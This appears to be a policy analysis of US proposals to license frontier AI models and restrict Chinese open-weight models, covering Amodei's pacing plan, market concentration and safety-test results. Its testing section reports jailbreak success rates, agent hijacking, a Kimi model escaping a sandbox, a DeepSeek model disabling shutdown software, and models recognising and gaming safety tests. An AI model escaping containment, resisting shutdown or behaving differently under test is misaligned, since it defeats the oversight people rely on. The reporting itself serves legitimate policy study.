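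American open-weight developers would then wait longer for permission than closed ones, or fail to get it. Chinese developers could go on publishing weights without US approval. Approval could set the United States back most in open models, where it is already behind. At a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, few open-weight models would need approval today, since the largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that by October. But Nvidia plans to spend heavily on compute for open models, so its later ones could exceed the threshold. A rule based on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, could apply to open models sooner.

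Strict rules on publishing weights would also help protect the lead. Once an American company publishes a frontier model's weights, Chinese laboratories have the model itself and no longer need to distil it. Delaying such a release would therefore delay their access to the model by almost as long, so the United States would lose little of its lead over China. This matters little while the best American open models trail Kimi, but it would matter if a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI considered publishing one of its best models.

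### Whether an accident would cost more time

Supporters of approval reply that a serious accident could set American AI back further than any review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability for this scenario.

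Governments do react to accidents by stopping an industry. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year. The accident is also evidence against approval as a safeguard, because the plant had a licence. In June 2026, a report of a minor bypass led to Fable 5 being taken off the market for 19 days, longer than general customers waited for GPT-5.6.

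As a rough calculation, suppose an accident led Washington to halt AI development for a year, and China slowed by half as much. The United States would lose six months of its lead. On the same assumption, a one-month approval delay would shorten the lead by half a month. Judged only by its effect on the lead, safety approval would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than about eight percentage points. If the halt lasted only three months, the cut would have to exceed about 33 percentage points, which few reviews could reliably achieve.

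The case for approval is stronger if the damage from an accident is included. Preventing a 1% chance of a $200 billion loss is worth $2 billion, about three times what a month's delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size under the earlier assumptions. Protecting the lead over China is a poor reason to require approval, but preventing an accident could be a good one if reviewers can spot dangerous models. The June tests give reason to doubt that they can, since weeks of government testing missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found.

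### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, which he calls pacing the frontier. In July, before he took up the idea, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In September he argued that spending an extra year or two on safety before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

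On 30 November he published an outline for a law. In Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline has five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors
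- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the government could block models that fail testing, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period internally.

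The waiting period would slow development, and the lost time would add up each year. Suppose each new model makes a laboratory's research 25% faster than the previous one, and a new model arrives every 180 days. With a 90-day wait, researchers would use the older model half the time, so their average speed would be 10% lower than with no wait. The United States would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The loss would be 0.8 months with a 60-day wait and about 0.2 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. If new models speed up research by more than 25%, the loss would be larger, but so would the danger the wait is meant to reduce.

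In response to the objection about China, Amodei says the United States has other ways to restrain it and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, according to thezvi's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls to restrain China. Thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. By the figures above, a six-month lead would remain long enough to absorb a 90-day wait for about five years if China kept its pace. If American research stopped completely, the lead would be gone in six months to a year.

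However, his plan relies on tighter controls on China, which Washington may not deliver. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that as of September the administration had avoided punishing Chinese companies for distillation, partly because Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American weapons and data centres need. The government has since tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. American laboratories could improve their security without Beijing's cooperation or a trade dispute. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the lead, because if American companies continue at full speed, China might steal their most capable models soon after they are finished.

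Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that case-by-case review could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval", since nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. Charlie Bullock pointed out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was the company's own draft, which he said contained none of the sensible measures in the essay.

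The largest unknown is whether China would slow down too. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, applies a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the other country sprints to catch up. Cutting the trailing country's chip supply does not end the sprint in the model, which ends when that country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The article criticises Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

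The Chinese foreign ministry rejected his call to keep restricting China's access to advanced technology and asked for cooperation instead. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could give Chinese officials evidence of the dangers, but neither has agreed to slow down.

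## Who would gain under each policy, and testing as an alternative

An approval regime or a restriction on Chinese models could change who makes money in the American market, even if it reduced the US lead over China only slightly. The table compares four cases, assuming that a restriction would cover both American companies that host the models and the Chinese developers' own services, and that an approval regime would in practice bind only developers within reach of American courts.

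| | Neither policy | Restriction only | Approval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed labs | Sales grow, but cheap Chinese models hold prices down | Gain, because customers lose their cheapest alternative | Mixed: releases come later, but review costs little beside their revenue | Probably gain at home, because cheap rivals disappear, though releases come later |
| Smaller American developers | Can build on free Chinese weights, but struggle to sell base models of their own | Makers of base models gain customers; companies that fine-tune Chinese weights lose their starting point | Lose if the law covers them, because a small company feels the cost and the wait more | Those who need Chinese weights lose; others gain only if the approval law exempts them |
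| Hosting providers | Sell whichever open model is best | Lose many of their most popular models | Keep Chinese models but wait for American ones | Lose Chinese models and wait for American ones |
| Chip makers | Sell to closed labs, hosts and companies with their own machines | Small loss, because higher prices reduce use and fewer buyers remain | Small loss if late releases delay spending on chips | Small loss, for both reasons |
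| Business users | Low prices and wide choice, but must check safety themselves | Pay more and have less control | Get new American models later, though perhaps safer ones | Pay more and wait longer, though perhaps for safer models |

If the law required approval for frontier models but did not restrict Chinese ones, hosts could sell the next GLM on the day Z.ai published it, while the next version of Amazon's Ergo waited for a permit. A safety law would then steer customers towards models that nobody had to test. Supporters of approval therefore have a reason to want either to restrict Chinese models too or to apply one rule to models from every country.

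Chip makers lose from restrictions because they sell to whoever runs a model. If model use moved to a few large companies such as Google and Amazon, which design some of their own chips, Nvidia would also face buyers with more bargaining power.

### Market concentration

Economists measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each seller's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that three closed labs take 35%, 25% and 15% of American spending on model access, and that five hosts selling open models take 5% each. The index is 2,200. Suppose a ban then removes Chinese models, which account for 15 of the hosts' 25 points. A rough estimate from OpenRouter's figures is that a quarter of that spending would move to other open models and the rest to closed ones. The closed labs would then have about 40%, 29% and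 17%, each host would have under 3%, and the index would be about 2,780.

The 2023 federal merger guidelines presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. A ban is not a merger, but a rise of nearly 600 points is large by that standard. The result depends on how much Americans actually spend on Chinese models. If those models received 3% of US spending on AI models instead of 15%, the index would rise by about 105 points.

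Higher concentration affects customers mainly through prices. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites research finding that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved $25 billion that year. Its publisher, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has a stake in the issue. The savings figure overstates what a ban on Chinese models would cost, because it covers open models from every country and includes savings that most customers had not yet made.

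### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In July 2026 David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI from outside, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", as Axios reported. In August he repeated the charge against Anthropic in particular. He said it used fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily meet, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Spelled out, the argument is:

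1. The leading closed labs would profit from rules that remove or burden cheaper open models.
2. They are asking for such rules.
3. They want them for the profit, and safety is a pretext.
4. The government should therefore refuse.

The claim about profit is mostly right for a restriction. Amodei concedes in a July post for Anthropic (2026) that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". The claim is less certain for approval, since the releases Washington held up in June were Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

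There is little evidence that the labs are asking for a ban. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban. However, an unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies, without specifying which labs, bring the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Dean Ball of OpenAI also called the soft pressure he predicted a "happy middle ground", The Decoder reported, though it is unclear whether he spoke for the company.

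Anthropic asks for a crackdown on distillation, which Just Security calls an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source competitors. Whether that description is fair depends on the remedy. If Anthropic closes fraudulent accounts, American buyers of Moonshot's Kimi models lose nothing. Treasury sanctions on Moonshot would end Amazon's contract to sell Kimi K3, which is close to a ban on that model. Just Security would prefer that Anthropic file a complaint with the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country but would require Anthropic to prove its case.

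Anthropic and OpenAI both support compulsory testing. Anthropic wants it for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones. Under OpenAI's June framework, private assessors would test models before release and developers would remain liable for severe harms, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated version.

Outsiders can't observe Anthropic's motives, but some evidence counts against the simplest version of the charge that its warnings about AI were a plan to hurt rivals. The Financial Times found that five in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics say those warnings helped bring about the June order against Anthropic's own models. If they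 are right, the warnings hurt Anthropic first. This doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic could have misjudged such a plan.

Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a rule can enrich a company and still be worth having. Kahn uses restaurants as an example. Large chains can probably meet food-safety rules more cheaply than family businesses, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because restaurants don't need an inspector to approve each new dish, and Sacks mainly objects to models queuing for approval.

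It is more useful to judge a rule by what it would achieve than by which companies profit from it. A ban on Chinese models would protect poorly against hackers because, as Amodei points out, the people likely to misuse the models are not legitimate American businesses. Compulsory testing does better, since it would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI first.

Large labs could still capture the process if they wrote the tests, because they could choose ones that their own products pass. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also from Just Security, proposes that the government write its standards with American developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

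### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Some compliance costs are the same for every company, so they take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose that writing a safety plan, paying auditors and staffing a compliance office costs $10 million a year. That is 0.015% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, 2% for one with $500 million, and 20% for one with $50 million. Amodei says Anthropic tries to avoid this effect by favouring exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training budget, so that the rules slow the largest labs and help their smaller competitors.

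The July text of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish information about a new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a further review only for very large developers, in which a licensed verifier judges whether their framework and risk monitoring are adequate.

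The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That draft did not cover developers with revenue of $50 million or less. California's and New York's laws do cover small frontier developers but impose the heavier duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

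Revenue is a poor measure of a young AI company, which may have raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act therefore also defines spending on AI development, a measure that would cover such a company. But the definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so if a threshold used that total, a developer that spent more on testing its models could end up in a stricter tier.

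Thresholds spare small companies paperwork, but those companies could still lose a supplier. A start-up that fine-tunes Amazon's Ergo would be exempt from review but would still have to wait if Amazon needed a permit for the next version. Thresholds also don't help Amazon and Nvidia, the companies most likely to publish strong American open models, because they are too large for any exemption.

### Selling any model that passes a test

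One proposal would combine the two policies by letting companies offer any model in the United States, Chinese or American, once it had passed safety tests. Just Security proposes testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons or escape human control, and withdrawing a model if later tests find a flaw. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told a House hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The rule would remove the advantage that Chinese models gain from licensing without restrictions on them, but American companies would still face competition from any Chinese model that passed.

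The existing bills don't settle who would submit a model for testing when a company in Beijing has already published its weights. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would place its testing duty on the developer, even for an open release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate licensing bill, likewise defines deployment as something the developer does. An American host that sold an untested Kimi model would therefore seem to break neither rule.

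The Chinese developer could submit its own model. Moonshot, which shares in American hosts' revenue from K3, has more reason to do so than Z.ai, which earns nothing from hosts. Chinese developers disclose little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies. Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that its model had found and now reports such flaws through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

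The American host could submit the model instead, because it holds the weights and is subject to American courts. But once one host had paid for a test, its rivals could sell the same model without paying, so each host would prefer to wait for another to buy the test unless they shared the fee.

The simplest option is for the government to test published weights, which it can download without waiting for anyone's permission. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and CAISI and its British counterpart published their first hacking results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot unveiled it. Hosts would then only have to check a list of models that had passed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year. CAISI would still lack the code and training data that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand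 from developers.

Like a ban on hosts, the rule could push customers to the Chinese developers' own services unless it covered those too.

A test of a model's weights doesn't show how every service built on them will behave. Agarwal (2026), an audit by the small firm Anzen Research, tested K3 on a service with the provider's filter and reasoning turned on, and on another company's servers with neither. The results differed enough that the audit concluded a single score is too unstable to base policy on.

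This suggests one way to divide liability. A host would be liable for selling a model that had not passed the test, for weakening its safeguards, or for ignoring a withdrawal. The developer would be liable for flaws in the weights that the test had missed. But an American victim could rarely collect damages from a Chinese developer. Congress would have to choose between leaving that loss with the victim and putting it on the host, as the abandoned executive order would have done.

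Suppose that, under strict liability, a host earns $10 million a year from a Chinese model and faces a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million claim. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, or 5% of that revenue, which the host could add to its prices. A large cloud company could also survive an actual claim. A small host would need insurance or have to stop selling the model, so strict liability would concentrate hosting in the largest clouds. Hosts currently leave much of this risk with customers. Microsoft, for example, states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones.

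A market test would not cover most private copies of the models, and neither would most of the proposed restrictions. Officials could reach some private copies through contracts. A federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information began as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts, and a testing standard could become one too. Attackers would ignore these rules, so a market test can protect the customers of hosted models but does little to protect anyone from criminals who have downloaded the weights.

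### How Chinese models do in safety and security tests

The most cited evidence against Chinese models is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

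In a test with a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into dropping its refusals, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures don't show how often the models would answer such requests without a jailbreak. In CAISI's simulated tests of agent hijacking, which uses hidden instructions to take over a model while it works, DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

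Non-Chinese models were also vulnerable to jailbreaks. In early 2025 Cisco, the network equipment company, tested an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful prompts. It worked every time on DeepSeek's model, 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% of the time on the other models, according to SecurityWeek.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, for FAR.AI, a safety research group. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but with any of three jailbreaks it complied 98 to 100% of the time. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model.

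Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July 2026 assessment. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that a program kept refining, though not as long as the American closed models. It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

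Part of the gap exists because CAISI tested American models as their developers sell them, including any separate filters, but tested Chinese models with no added filters, as a company running its own copy would use them. A host could narrow the gap by adding filters.

Results for Kimi K3 are less reassuring. In joint American and British tests, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking work. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take as a sign that it can attack small, weakly defended businesses once it has a way in. Four closed models on general release had also completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. K3 also escaped a British test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes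 UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It did no reported harm, whereas escaped models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations.

Chinese testers find problems too. A state research institute rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as medium risk in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 34 evaluations and found it safer than earlier V4 models. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

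The tests support the claim that Chinese models are easier to misuse and hijack than the leading American closed models. But GLM-5.2 resists hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models did, so the tests don't support that claim for every Chinese model. No published result compares Ergo with GLM-5.2 or K3 on these tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain between Chinese and American open models.

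The effect of a market test on competition would depend on the pass mark. If a model only had to refuse direct requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass. If it also had to resist known jailbreaks, V4 Pro would fail and GLM-5.2 might pass on hacking but not on biology. If examiners assumed that users would strip out the safeguards, every sufficiently capable open-weight model would fail, including American ones. Two papers that both call for safety tests expect different results. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing, so its policy would be nearly a ban, while *Regulate, Don't Ban* presents testing as a way to keep Chinese models on sale.

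Tests are also becoming less reliable. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). If a model from any country behaves better when it suspects a test, it could pass and then act differently for customers.

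### Open models in cyber defence

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of an open model helping a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which contained real attack commands. After commercial services blocked the requests, the open model GLM-5.2 did the work in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

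Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's note *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also lists authorised security testing and sensitive data analysis among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

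One case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Amodei doubts that they do, especially in biology, where he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while a vaccine campaign would take years. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it.

A safety test could penalize GLM-5.2 for the quality that made it useful. CAISI counted the model's failure to refuse any work on exploits as a weakness, but Hugging Face needed a model that would read exploits. A market-access rule would not have stopped Hugging Face, which ran its own copy, but a smaller company that had to rent GLM-5.2 from a host could have lost access if the model had failed the test. Regulators could avoid this by letting hosts sell such models to verified security teams, much as Anthropic gave selected partners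 access to Mythos 5.
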